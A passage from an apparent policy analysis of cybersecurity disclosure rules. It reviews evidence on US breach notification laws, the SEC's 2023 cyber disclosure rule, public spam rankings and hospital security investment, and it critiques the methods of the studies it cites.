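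If the attacks were otherwise alike, a firm that cared only about its share price would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. But managers seem to withhold the worse attacks, so part of the 3.6% loss on discovery reflects severity. Disclosing those attacks would probably have cost more than 0.7%, so the firm would do better to stay silent at higher chances of discovery too. A mandate could therefore impose a substantial cost on the firms with the most to hide, if it made them disclose.

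Managers appear to fear the market's reaction to disclosure. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that share prices became more likely to crash suddenly after states adopted these laws. They suggest that managers stored up bad news to avoid an overreaction from the market, which does not protect customers.

### Lenders and treasurers

Banks assess a borrower's risks before they lend and price them into the loan. Nishant Agarwal, Chandrani Chatterjee and Swetha Agarwal compared borrowing costs as states adopted notification laws at different times. They found that the laws made loans more expensive because lenders allowed for future costs such as litigation, according to the University of Western Australia's *Data breach laws drive up private debt costs* (2024). In *Study*, a press release from Chatterjee's university, Lopez (2025)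 puts the average increase at 39 basis points, or 0.39 percentage points, and the cost at about $2.7 million a year. Those numbers imply a loan of roughly $700 million, so the dollar figure must refer to one large borrower.

The increase was larger in industries prone to breaches and at companies with weak internal controls. It was smaller at companies that invested in cybersecurity or had a technology officer in their leadership. Lenders thus seem to reward protection before a breach, as the deterrence view requires. However, some borrowers may only appoint a technology officer.

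Other studies examine loans to companies that have had a breach. Huang and Wang found that these companies paid higher interest and more often had to put up collateral, and that the effect was stronger once notification laws were in force. Their sample covered 139 breaches and 1,081 loans, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the extra interest came to about 40 basis points. Dark Reading's *Data Breaches Drive Higher Loan Interest Rates* compares this with 28 points for weak internal controls and 65 for having to correct published accounts. Binfare (2020) found that lenders raised their margins by 15% to 20% after a breach, and by more at companies that had focused less on risk management.

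Given these results, the 39-point increase looks suspiciously high. It is almost identical to the increase after an actual breach, but only a small share of companies have a publicised breach in any year, so the possibility of having to announce one should add much less to the price of a loan. Many states adopted their laws between 2005 and 2009, when the financial crisis was disrupting lending, and comparisons between early and late adopters may partly reflect that disruption. The variation between companies is better evidence that lenders were reacting to the laws, because a general rise in interest rates would not obviously exclude companies with good security.

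The finding is also somewhat at odds with Ashraf and Sunder's result that the cost of equity fell after the same laws. One possible explanation is that shareholders benefit if a law makes managers more careful, while lenders gain little when a company does well and lose heavily if a lawsuit bankrupts it.

Companies also prepared for higher costs by holding more cash. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* estimates that the laws raised cash holdings by 0.76% of a company's assets, or about $7.6 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. The increase came from small companies, young companies and those that paid no dividends. These companies find it hardest to borrow in an emergency and have the least to spare for security.

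Lenders and treasurers care about whether a company can pay its debts and bills, not particularly about whether shoppers feel betrayed. If both prepared for higher costs after the laws passed, they presumably expected breaches to bring legal bills, investigations or lost business that companies could have avoided by staying silent. Insurance covers only some of these costs, and no cyber policy pays for a damaged reputation. Even if lenders and treasurers overestimated the danger, their expectations still affect a company's costs.

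### Courts and regulators

Lawsuits are one of the costs lenders considered. Romanosky and colleagues found that about half of the known federal suits over data breaches between 2000 and 2011 ended in a settlement, according to a summary in *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*. Defendants settled 30% more often when the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or sued as a class.

But the need to show an injury stops many victims from getting that far. Shareholders who sue face a similar obstacle. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, notes that their lawyers have struggled to connect cyber incidents with measurable harm to investors. It suggests that a lasting fall in the share price, of the kind ISS reported, could help them.

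Even well-known breaches have cost large companies little relative to their revenue. Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, cites figures showing that breaches at Home Depot, Sony and Target each cost less than 1% of a year's revenue. Target's initial losses were $252 million. Insurance paid $90 million and tax deductions saved another $57 million, which left $105 million, or about 0.1% of sales. Most incidents cost far less. Maréchal and colleagues cite Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, about what a typical firm spent on IT security in a year.

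Regulators occasionally impose much larger costs. In 2018, Uber settled with the states for $148 million, about 1.3% of that year's revenue, after concealing a breach for a year. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, about 17% of its previous year's revenue, to settle with federal and state authorities. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Equifax had failed to take reasonable steps to secure its network, including fixing a known flaw. Disclosure exposed the failure, but the penalty depended on a separate duty to protect the data.

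Who is liable for losses can affect security more than how much a firm spends. Hydari and colleagues cite a 1994 comparison of banks by the security researcher Ross Anderson. British banks could blame customers for disputed withdrawals, while American banks generally had to bear the loss. The British banks spent more on security equipment, largely to show diligence, but the American banks had better security.

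### What firms cut and what they buy after a breach

Studies of company accounts disagree on whether disclosure leads firms to invest more. Singh, Rana and colleagues, in *The Influence of Data Breach Disclosures on R&D*, examined 928 disclosed breaches at 355 listed US companies between 2004 and 2024, following each company for two to five years afterwards. Research and development (R&D) spending, which had averaged 11% of sales, fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and technology companies cut it most. Singh and colleagues argue that companies shift money from long-term projects to repairs and security to reassure customers and investors.

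They did not measure security spending, so they cannot show where the money went. Some of their figures are also hard to believe. Unless they measured marketing relative to its average, their fullest model implies that marketing spending alone would lower the average company's R&D by about 20% of sales, nearly twice its total R&D spending.

Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, found the opposite for R&D, which rose after data breaches, as did the value of property and equipment. They matched companies that suffered 338 cyber incidents with similar companies in the same industries and followed both groups for a year. Across all types of incident, selling and administrative costs were about 7% higher after two quarters. Ransomware attacks cut earnings without a comparable rise in investment.

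The two R&D results are unlikely to both be right, even though Singh and colleagues measured R&D as a share of sales. For R&D to rise by 5% while falling from 11% to 9% of sales, sales would have to grow by 28%, which is unlikely after a breach. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* also conflicts with Mutallimov and colleagues, because it finds that companies cut capital spending and acquisitions after a breach and built up cash.

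None of these studies isolates security investment. Equipment may include new servers, and administrative costs include lawyers as well as security staff. A company could also pay for better security by cutting research, so security investment could rise while total investment stayed the same or fell. This would still protect customers, but society would lose some of the research. All three studies also measure the combined effect of a breach and its disclosure, as does Bana and colleagues' study of hiring.

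### Pressure before a breach

Lenders are the most likely to put pressure on a firm before a breach. How much that pressure should change its security budget depends on how much of the extra interest better security would save. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a cost that a firm pays regardless of its security gives it no reason to spend more. If better security saved the firm 10 of the 39 basis points, it would save about $700,000 a year on a $700 million loan, enough to pay several security engineers. A small firm with a $1 million loan would save $1,000 a year.

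Shareholders react only after a breach, but the managers of a small listed company may see what happens to similar companies and act before they have a breach themselves. At large companies the fall in the share price is harder to detect, and the threat of a regulator's penalty probably matters more than the share price to those that hold data on millions of people. Private firms with little bank debt have no stock-market investors and few lenders, so they are deterred mainly by the risk of losing customers, and the evidence that customers react to breaches is the weakest of all.

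Even firms under pressure may not improve their security. Oyima-Antseleve compared security ratings, insurance and cash holdings at large and medium-sized listed companies in 2022 and 2023. Some companies strengthened their defences in anticipation of a breach, while others bought insurance or built up cash. Companies with cyber insurance tended to be at greater risk and suffer more attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that they were using insurance in place of security, although companies at greater risk also have more reason to buy insurance.

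## What SEC guidance and the 2023 SEC rule changed

The SEC's 2023 rule led listed companies to publish a lot of new text about how they manage security, but investors showed no measurable reaction to it. The rule's effect on security investment is still unknown.

### From guidance to a binding rule

In 2011, SEC staff issued guidance on how existing disclosure rules applied to cyber risks and incidents. In 2018, the commissioners issued their own guidance, which stressed that companies need procedures for reporting incidents to the people who decide on disclosure and warned insiders not to trade on news of an incident before it was public. Neither document created a new duty. The commissioners unanimously approved the 2018 guidance, though several thought it too weak, according to Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026).

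SEC staff could press companies to follow the guidance by sending comment letters to ask them to explain or expand parts of their filings. Calderon and Gao (2022), whose work Haapamäki and Sihvonen summarise, found that letters about cybersecurity increased in 2011 but not after the 2018 guidance. Companies took 26 days on average to reply, and only about a tenth replied within the ten days the SEC recommends.

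The July 2023 rule turned guidance into two requirements. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Because the deadline runs from that judgement rather than from the attack, a company that wants more time has a reason to judge slowly, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay. The company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response.

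The other duty, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to disclose their cybersecurity practices in Item 1C of each annual report. They must describe how they identify and manage material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks, and which managers are responsible and what expertise they have. Item 106 requires only disclosure, so a company with no processes for identifying or managing these risks can comply by saying so.

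AT&T's filings, which Haapamäki and Sihvonen quote, illustrate both duties. In February 2024, the company's first Item 1C section described a "large team of highly trained security professionals across multiple countries". In April, hackers copied records of customers' calls and texts from AT&T's workspace on an outside cloud platform. AT&T reported the theft on Form 8-K in July, after the Justice Department approved a delay. The description of the team may have been accurate, but investors could not have told from it how well AT&T protected data held by a supplier.

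### Attempts to repeal the rule

Industry groups want the SEC to withdraw both duties. In May 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned it to rescind the four-day incident-reporting requirement (DLA Piper, *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*, 2025). In SIFMA's *Petition for rulemaking*, they also expressed "significant concerns" about the rest of the rule. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, then opened a review of all of Regulation S-K. In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he invited comments by 13 April on how to stop the regulation from compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. The same five associations responded by asking the SEC to repeal Item 106 as well (SIFMA, *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026).

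The SEC planned to propose changes to "rationalize disclosure practices" in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). That description is broad enough to include Item 106. In November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed amending the rules on executive pay, but not Item 106. A petition does not suspend a rule, and the SEC normally has to propose an amendment and consider comments before adopting it. Companies therefore still had to make both kinds of disclosure in late 2026.

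The SEC has been less successful in court. In October 2023, it sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software to break into government agencies and companies. The SEC alleged that the company's website described strong controls on passwords and access while employees knew of serious weaknesses. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed the claim about the website to proceed. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

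The SolarWinds case concerned statements made before the 2023 rule, so it did not test the rule. But it was pending when lawyers drafted the first Item 1C sections, and it gave them a good reason to avoid precise claims about their companies' defences. The SEC's decision to drop the case somewhat weakened both that reason to be vague and the incentive to be truthful, although shareholders can still sue over a misleading annual report.

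### More text, less of a signal

The earlier guidance had already led companies to write more about cyber risk. According to Haapamäki and Sihvonen's summary, Gao and co-authors (2020) studied annual reports from 2007 to 2018 and found that more companies discussed cyber risk, and at greater length, with a noticeable rise after the 2011 guidance. Large companies, those in data-intensive industries and those that had been breached disclosed the most.

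Li, No and Wang (2018), also as summarized by Haapamäki and Sihvonen, found that few companies mentioned cyber risk before 2011, and those that did were more likely to suffer an incident later. After the guidance, mentioning cyber risk became common and was less strongly linked to later incidents. This gives some reason to doubt that the extra text was very informative.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in security. Of 1,000 companies, 100 face a serious threat and have a 20% chance of a breach each year, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. Before the guidance, 80 of the threatened companies and 20 of the others mention cyber risk. After the guidance, all 100 threatened companies and 800 of the others do.

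| | Breach rate among companies that mention cyber risk | Breach rate among companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the guidance | 16.4% | 2.4% |
| After the guidance | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Before the guidance, investors could learn a lot from whether a company mentioned cyber risk, but afterward they could learn very little from this. They could still learn something from what each company wrote, provided the disclosures differed.

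Investors do seem to read the text when they have a reason to. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite a study by Chen, Henry and Jiang (2023) of the annual reports that companies published after a breach. Share prices fell if the report did not expand its discussion of cyber risk, but did not react if it did. A company can therefore avoid this penalty by writing more, without spending anything on security.

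### What companies wrote in the first year

Haapamäki and Sihvonen collected the Item 1C sections of annual reports filed in 2024, the first year companies had to include them. After excluding very small companies, funds, shell companies and those with missing data, they had 3,440 reports. They trained a classifier to sort sentences by topic so they could compare the new section with the older section on risk factors.

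| | Risk factors, 2023 | Risk factors, 2024 | Item 1C, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm from cyber risks | 76% | 76% | 13% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16% | 16% | 43% |
| Board oversight | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Management's role | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Other topics | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Median number of sentences on cybersecurity | 25 | 26 | 29 |

Companies left their risk sections almost unchanged and added a median of 29 sentences, mostly on governance, rather than simply moving old text to a new heading.

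Haapamäki and Sihvonen measure the difference between two sets of topics with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of topic *i* in the two texts. It is zero when the shares are identical. The median company's risk section changed by only 0.01 from one year to the next, while its Item 1C section differed from its risk section by 5.92. The second figure is probably so high because the ratio becomes enormous when one text hardly mentions a topic. With the average shares in the table, *D* is about 1.2, which is still a very large difference. Since the rule prescribes the new topics, this mainly shows that companies complied.

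Haapamäki and Sihvonen assessed the quality of the new text with three measures. Length averaged 739 words. "Bloat", the share of the text that disappears when a language model summarises it, averaged 59%. "Specificity", the number of names, dates, figures and similar details relative to the number of words, averaged 5%.

The bloat figure compares well with the 79% that earlier research found in the part of the annual report where managers discuss their results. But those discussions are usually much longer, and a long text may shrink proportionally more when summarized even if it is no more repetitive. The specificity measure is also limited, because a company can raise its score by naming a committee or a well-known security framework without revealing whether its staff install patches on time.

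Larger companies wrote longer disclosures, averaging about 900 words for companies worth over $10 billion and about 500 for those worth under $10 million. Companies' disclosures also resembled those of their closest competitors in length and specificity. Together, the characteristics that Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested, including size and industry, explained only 16% to 18% of the variation between companies, so managers and their lawyers still had considerable discretion.

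A company's security record made no clear difference to its disclosure. In Haapamäki and Sihvonen's results, companies that had previously disclosed an attack wrote 1.4% more than others (95% confidence interval from 2% less to 5% more). This is a fairly precise finding of no effect, since even a 5% increase would be only about 40 words. Known weaknesses in IT controls did not predict length, bloat or specificity either. Technology companies wrote about 11% more, although the paper's summary lists them among those that did not differ.

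Under the earlier guidance, companies that had suffered a breach disclosed more than others. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that a mandate removes this difference by making every company describe the same processes, but they also say that companies with a poor record may be strategically holding back. Either way, investors could not identify such companies from the length or detail of the new section.

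Haapamäki and Sihvonen also argue that companies at greater risk of litigation cut their disclosures to protect themselves. They measure that risk by the share of legal language in the whole annual report, which is only loosely related to the chance of a lawsuit. The effect is also small, since a company one standard deviation above the average on this measure wrote about 2% less. Fear of lawsuits may still have made all companies cautious, but an effect shared by all companies would not show up in a comparison between them.

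### No visible reaction from investors

Share prices usually move when companies announce their earnings, so Haapamäki and Sihvonen excluded annual reports published at about the same time, which left 1,204 filings. They measured how far each share price moved in either direction, relative to the market, over three days, and how much trading exceeded its usual level. Neither was related to the length, bloat or specificity of the Item 1C section.

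The estimate for specificity is reasonably precise. On their figures, the share price of a company whose text was one standard deviation more specific than average moved nearly the same amount as others, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 percentage points. The test could still have missed a $3 million change in the value of a $1 billion company, which is more than many companies of that size would spend on a few extra security engineers.

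The test compares companies that all had to publish an Item 1C section, so it cannot show whether the rule changed how investors respond to annual reports in general. That would require comparing filings from before and after the rule. Haapamäki and Sihvonen do make a before-and-after comparison in their study of earnings calls, which covers 345 companies whose calls had touched on cybersecurity. They compared US companies with foreign companies outside the rule in 2023 and 2024. Discussion of cybersecurity in the question-and-answer sessions rose slightly more at the US companies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

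They also looked at companies that had forgotten Item 1C and added it later in a separate amendment, which investors could download and which was mainly about cybersecurity. These amendments had an estimated 25% more downloads than expected based on other amendments. But only 11 companies made this mistake, and the confidence interval runs from 14% fewer downloads to 82% more, so this part of the study gives little evidence either way.

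### Whether investors already knew

Haapamäki and Sihvonen offer an explanation more favorable to the rule. In a theory by Gigler and Hemmer (1998), investors get their news from faster sources, and mandatory annual reports confirm it. A chief executive who announces a good quarter knows that audited accounts will follow, which discourages exaggeration. Share prices may hardly move when the accounts appear, but the accounts are still useful because they make the earlier news more reliable. On this reading, incident reports on Form 8-K provide the news about cybersecurity, and Item 1C confirms it.

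This fits financial accounts much better than it fits Item 1C. No auditor has to check what a company says there about its security processes. Item 1C also covers those processes in general, whereas an incident report describes a single attack. And only 32 of the 1,204 companies had filed an incident report under the new rule in the year before their annual report, so nearly all of them had no such report for Item 1C to confirm.

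Investors could have learned about companies' security from other sources, such as commercial security ratings or meetings with managers. The lower borrowing costs of companies that invested in security suggest that at least some lenders had such information before 2023. But share prices would also stay the same if investors found the new sections useless, which Haapamäki and Sihvonen acknowledge they cannot rule out.

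Investors' reactions to surprising facts could help separate the two explanations. If a company's first Item 1C section revealed that nobody in management had any security experience, investors who found the section useful should have reacted, unless they already knew. Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested "unexpected" disclosures, but they meant text that was longer or more specific than a company's characteristics would predict, which need not contain any surprising facts.

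Either explanation counts against the deterrence view, because under both, the yearly description in Item 1C adds no pressure on managers. Investors who ignore the description won't reward a company for having better security to describe, and those who already knew how good its security was could reward or punish it without the rule.

### Changes inside companies

Item 106 could affect security even without pressure from investors. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed four people: a research chief and a board member from two listed security companies, the head of a cybersecurity trade association, and a finance chief who sits on an audit committee. All four thought companies wrote the new sections to satisfy the regulator and revealed little about their operations. They thought the main benefit was that companies document internally who is responsible for security, which helps boards oversee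 it.

*Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*, Aalto University's press release about the study, states as a conclusion that the rule increased internal documentation and made cyber risks more visible to senior managers. The study did not measure either effect. The evidence for them comes from four interviews, and three of the interviewees work in an industry that profits when companies take security more seriously.

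The rule could still plausibly lead companies to invest more in security. A company that must name the board committee responsible for cyber risk has to give some committee that responsibility. The head of security then has a regular opportunity to tell directors what is missing, much as the security chiefs in the Berkeley interviews used notification laws to win arguments with their colleagues. Share prices would not reflect this, at least not within three days. But a company could also describe who is responsible without spending any more on security.

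Some opponents of the rule also believe it changes what companies do. SIFMA argues that Item 1C sections have become alike partly because companies adopt internal processes to match the rule and copy the processes their competitors describe. It objects that these may not be the processes a company needs most. According to BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda wants to simplify Item 106 to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". Supporters of deterrence hope the rule will have this effect. Neither SIFMA nor Uyeda offers figures on how often companies change their practices because of the rule.

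SIFMA also warns that the descriptions help attackers, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint that they are too similar to inform investors, since a generic paragraph about risk committees is of little use to either group. Both complaints can be true only of certain details, such as a particular officer's role. A criminal could use that detail to impersonate the officer in an email, but it tells investors little about the company's security.

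### Whether security investment changed

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the 2023 rule on security investment. Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured text, share prices and attention, but not budgets, staffing or executive appointments. Their data also cover only the first year, which gave companies little time to hire people or replace old systems.

SIFMA claims that the rule has made security worse at banks and securities firms because complying with Item 106 takes time and money away from strengthening their defences, but it doesn't say how much. Its argument works if a firm has a fixed security budget and pays for compliance out of it. In Gordon and Loeb's model, by contrast, a fixed compliance cost doesn't change the best level of security spending. Small firms with one overworked security team probably fit SIFMA's description better than large banks do.

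Counts of job listings for 2024 do not isolate the rule's effect on hiring. Employers advertised more jobs for lawyers who specialise in security and fewer security jobs overall, as sceptics would expect if companies had responded to the rule with careful wording. But technology companies had been cutting jobs since 2022, and new state privacy laws gave employers another reason to hire lawyers. The overall counts also include private companies and public bodies, which the SEC rule does not cover.

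Fewer job listings need not mean fewer staff. Suppose a security team of 100 loses 20 members in a normal year, and the company advertises 20 jobs to replace them. The next year only 10 leave and the company adds five posts, so it advertises 15 jobs. Listings have fallen by a quarter, although the team has grown by 5%. A rise in listings for security lawyers may look large in percentage terms because there were few such jobs to begin with. Companies also recruit more lawyers after a breach, whatever the SEC requires.

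A better test could use the rule's starting date. Item 106 applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023. Companies whose year ended on 31 December had to publish their first description in early 2024, while those whose year ended on 30 September had until late 2024. Researchers could compare security hiring or software updates in the two groups between those deadlines. If hiring rose first at the companies that had to report first, the rule would be a likely cause.

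Even this test would probably underestimate the effect. The SEC proposed the rule in March 2022, so companies in both groups had time to prepare, and many security improvements take longer than a few months. Retailers often end their financial years in January or February, so researchers would also have to compare companies within the same industry. Private companies could be used as a comparison group for longer, but they differ from listed companies in many other ways.

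### What voluntary disclosure can earn

Investors do seem to reward some companies that choose to disclose what they have done about security. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* examined 1,933 listed companies from 2006 to 2018 and found that those disclosing cybersecurity investments could raise money more cheaply from both shareholders and lenders. The study combines the two in the weighted average cost of capital,

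*WACC* = (*E*/*V*) · *r*<sub>E</sub> + (*D*/*V*) · *r*<sub>D</sub> · (1 − *t*)

where *E* and *D* are the values of the company's shares and debt, *V* is their sum, *r*<sub>E</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> are the returns that shareholders and lenders demand, and *t* is the tax rate, which matters because interest is tax-deductible.

A company with $600 million in shares, $400 million in debt and a 25% tax rate has a cost of capital of 7.8% if shareholders demand a 10% return and lenders 6%. If disclosure lowered those returns to 9.8% and 5.9%, the cost of capital would fall to 7.65%, saving $1.5 million a year on $1 billion of capital. These reductions are invented, but a change too small to notice in a share price can be large compared with a security budget.

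Companies that disclose their cybersecurity investments may be better managed, which would also lower their cost of capital. The study therefore relies partly on SEC comment letters, which the SEC sends for its own reasons and which push some companies to disclose. This works if the letters affect the cost of capital only through disclosures about cybersecurity investment. But a letter can raise several issues at once and lead a company to improve the rest of its annual report too. The study also uses attacks on similar companies as a prompt for disclosure, but such attacks may also lead a company to improve its security.

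The benefit was greater for companies with less boilerplate in their disclosures, more analyst coverage, more institutional shareholders or larger investments in security. This supports the conditional view, because the benefit depends on having something informative to disclose and an audience that can check it. Analysts who read about a new security programme, for example, may ask the company what it bought. As with cheaper loans, only the part of the benefit that depends on real investment encourages a company to spend more.

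A mandate may not produce the same reward. The companies in the study chose to disclose when most others did not, and they benefited most when their disclosures differed from their competitors'. Item 106 requires every company to disclose, but it does not require any of them to report how much they invest. A company with unusually good security can still report its investment, but if it later suffers a breach, plaintiffs may quote the disclosure as evidence that it spent too little.

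## Whether public rankings, regulator reports or added security duties do more

When researchers told American organisations that anyone could look up how much spam they sent, the worst senders cut it by about a third. Private reports with similar figures had no effect. This experiment is the best support so far for the conditional view, because the reports differed mainly in who could see them. The effect of security duties is harder to isolate, because laws such as the GDPR and NIS2 impose them together with disclosure. There is no evidence yet from CIRCIA, the main US law on confidential incident reports.

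### Ranking organisations by the spam they send

Most spam comes from computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. An organisation that sends a lot of it therefore probably has infected machines or stolen passwords. Anti-spam services keep email traps across the internet and record which networks send spam to them, so researchers can measure an organisation's spam without its help.

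An organisation has little reason to fix an infected computer that sends spam, because other people bear nearly all of the cost. Spam is therefore a hard test for any policy meant to make firms care about the harm they cause others. *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates that spam costs other people about 100 times what spammers earn from it.

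In May 2011, Tang and colleagues opened a website that named the ten networks sending the most spam in a country each month. They published lists for the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey, and withheld those for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran. Across the 1,718 networks studied, spam fell by about 16% in the countries with public lists relative to the others.

The researchers chose the four countries where they expected the most publicity, so spam there might have fallen faster anyway. Their data also begin only two months before the site opened. In the same year, Microsoft and others shut down Rustock, the largest known network of infected computers, and global spam immediately fell by a third. The shutdown may not have affected all eight countries equally.

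The lists may also have reassured some organisations. Organisations were less likely to reduce their spam when the worst sender in their country sent more, presumably because they looked good by comparison.

He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, ran a proper randomised experiment on 7,919 US organisations. Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, describes the design. The researchers sorted the organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size, and treated each member of a group differently:

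- **No contact.** The first organisation served as the control.
- **Private report.** The second received an email with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses responsible and its rank among its peers.
- **Public report.** The third received a similar email, which added that anyone could search for its figures on a public website.

Over the next six months, organisations with a private report sent as much spam as the control group. Among those with a public report, the top quarter of spammers cut their volume by a third, while smaller senders did not respond. Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers, thinks the smaller senders sent too little spam to worry about it. Technology companies and service organisations such as banks, hospitals and universities responded most strongly.

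Each treatment covered about 2,640 organisations, so the top quarter was only about 660, and Brooks gives no margin of error for the one-third reduction. An effect in one subgroup is also less reliable than one in the whole sample, unless the researchers chose the subgroup in advance. However, He and colleagues found significant peer effects within industries. If organisations in the control group improved because their competitors had, the comparison understates the effect of publicity.

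### A weaker result in Asia

Several of the same researchers tried a similar treatment on 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues report that half of the firms received up to three emails between July and November 2017, and the other half received none. The emails gave each firm's spam volume, the number of phishing websites (sites that imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords) on its network and its rank among its peers, with a link to a public page.

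The researchers measured spam and phishing with two sources each:

| Measure | Estimated change (logarithmic scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, first source | −0.135 | −0.269 to −0.001 |
| Spam, second source | −0.001 | −0.067 to +0.065 |
| Phishing sites, first source | +0.010 | −0.013 to +0.032 |
| Phishing sites, second source | −0.008 | −0.031 to +0.016 |

Only the first estimate is statistically significant, and barely so. If there were no real effect on any of four independent measures, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

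The first estimate is hard to interpret as a 13% reduction in spam because it is on a logarithmic scale. Most firms sent no spam that the source could detect, so Zhuang and colleagues added one to every count before taking logarithms. As a result, a drop from one message to none counts as much as a drop from 1,999 to 999.

Among firms that had sent spam before the experiment, the estimated fall in spam was much larger, equivalent to about 35%. Zhuang and colleagues selected these firms from the treated group and compared them with their matched controls. If the controls had not also been sending spam, some of the fall would have happened without the treatment, because firms usually recover from an infection.

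Spam fell clearly after the first two emails but not after the third, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude from this that firms stopped paying attention after a few months. However, the confidence interval for the third email's effect includes the estimates for the first two, so it is uncertain whether the effect faded.

Only about two fifths of the firms that received the emails opened one, and the researchers suspect that the emails reached technical staff but never came to the attention of customers or investors. The experiment also had no group that received only private reports, so it cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning about the problem.

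The phishing results suggest that incentives matter more than awareness. Hosting companies showed no response, and the evidence that other firms slightly reduced phishing sites is marginal. A hosting company earns revenue from the operator of a phishing site, while the victims are other companies' customers. For a ranking to change the hosting company's behavior, the harm to its reputation would have to outweigh that revenue.

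### What made publicity effective

In the American experiment, organisations that privately received plain numbers and a comparison with their peers did nothing, so the comparison worked only when it was public. Nobody tested a public report without the ranks, so we don't know whether publicity would be enough without the comparison.

The rankings also differed from most mandated disclosure because an outsider did the measuring. A company can fill its annual report with standard wording about risk committees, but it does not produce its own spam count. It also cannot lower that count by not looking for infections. Laws that rely on firms to discover their own breaches are weaker in this respect, because a firm that does not look may have nothing to report.

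Public rankings work only for faults that outsiders can observe. A company may send no spam and still give every employee access to its customer records. It could also improve its spam ranking by blocking outgoing mail from infected computers without removing the infection.

Repairs could cost very little. The security chief of one medical centre told Tang and colleagues that a single user had put the centre at the top of its country's list, and that a new password "stopped the spam immediately". Another user caused the same problem the next month. The security chief said the listing gave the centre an additional reason to "stay clean". The publicity evidently got his attention, but changing a password does not increase a security budget, and the experiments did not measure what organisations spent.

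### Separating disclosure from a security duty

The conditional view also predicts that disclosure does more when a firm has a security duty as well. A full test needs four groups of firms. In this invented example, average security spending is 100 where the law requires nothing:

| | No security duty | Security duty |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure mandate | 100 | 112 |
| Disclosure mandate | 104 | 120 |

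Disclosure adds 4 without the duty and 8 with it. The difference,

(120 − 112) − (104 − 100) = 4

is the extra effect of combining them, and the conditional view predicts that it is positive. A study that observes only the 100 and the 120 finds a rise of 20 and cannot tell whether disclosure caused all of it or none.

Some of the missing comparisons are possible in the United States, where banks and hospitals, but not most other businesses, had federal security rules while the states were adopting notification laws. Thaw (2015), in *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, concludes from earlier empirical work and an analysis of firms' incentives that disclosure rules should always be part of a broader framework of security regulation.

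His interviews with security chiefs help explain why. The chiefs had shifted spending towards encryption because a notification law exempted encrypted data. A duty to assess and manage all serious risks would have given them a reason to keep funding other defences. The exemption would still have encouraged them to favour encryption, so legislators would have to design the duty and the exemption together.

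Thaw also recommends that laws requiring notice only if a breach risks harming people should presume that notice is due. A firm whose investigation was inconclusive would then have to send notice, so it could no longer gain by investigating badly.

### Voluntary and required spending at hospitals

A security duty can make organisations spend money, but legally required spending may protect less than voluntary spending. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson examined this at 2,386 US hospitals, comparing proactive investment, made before any breach, with reactive investment, made after one. In a summary of the results, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson reports that proactive investment was associated with fewer security failures and was more cost-effective than reactive investment.

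The data came from an industry survey for 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, and the researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model. In its basic form, this is

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) · exp(β*x*)

where *h*(*t*) is the rate at which hospitals that have not yet had a failure have one at time *t*, *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the rate for a baseline hospital and *x* is the investment. If exp(β) is 0.8, a one-unit increase in investment goes with a failure rate a fifth lower at every point in time.

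Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investment did less good when hospitals made it under outside pressure than when they made it voluntarily. This complicates the case for security duties but does not defeat it. Hospitals that buy a protection voluntarily are probably the ones that expect to benefit most and have the staff to run it. A duty makes the other hospitals buy it too, so the average benefit should be lower even if every hospital gains.

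Suppose that 30 of 100 hospitals voluntarily buy a protection that lowers their yearly chance of a breach from 4% to 2%. A new duty then makes the other 70 buy it, but they use it half as well, so their chance falls only to 3%.

| | Expected breaches a year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary purchase only | 3.4 |
| Duty, and the first 30 hospitals stay at 2% | 2.7 |
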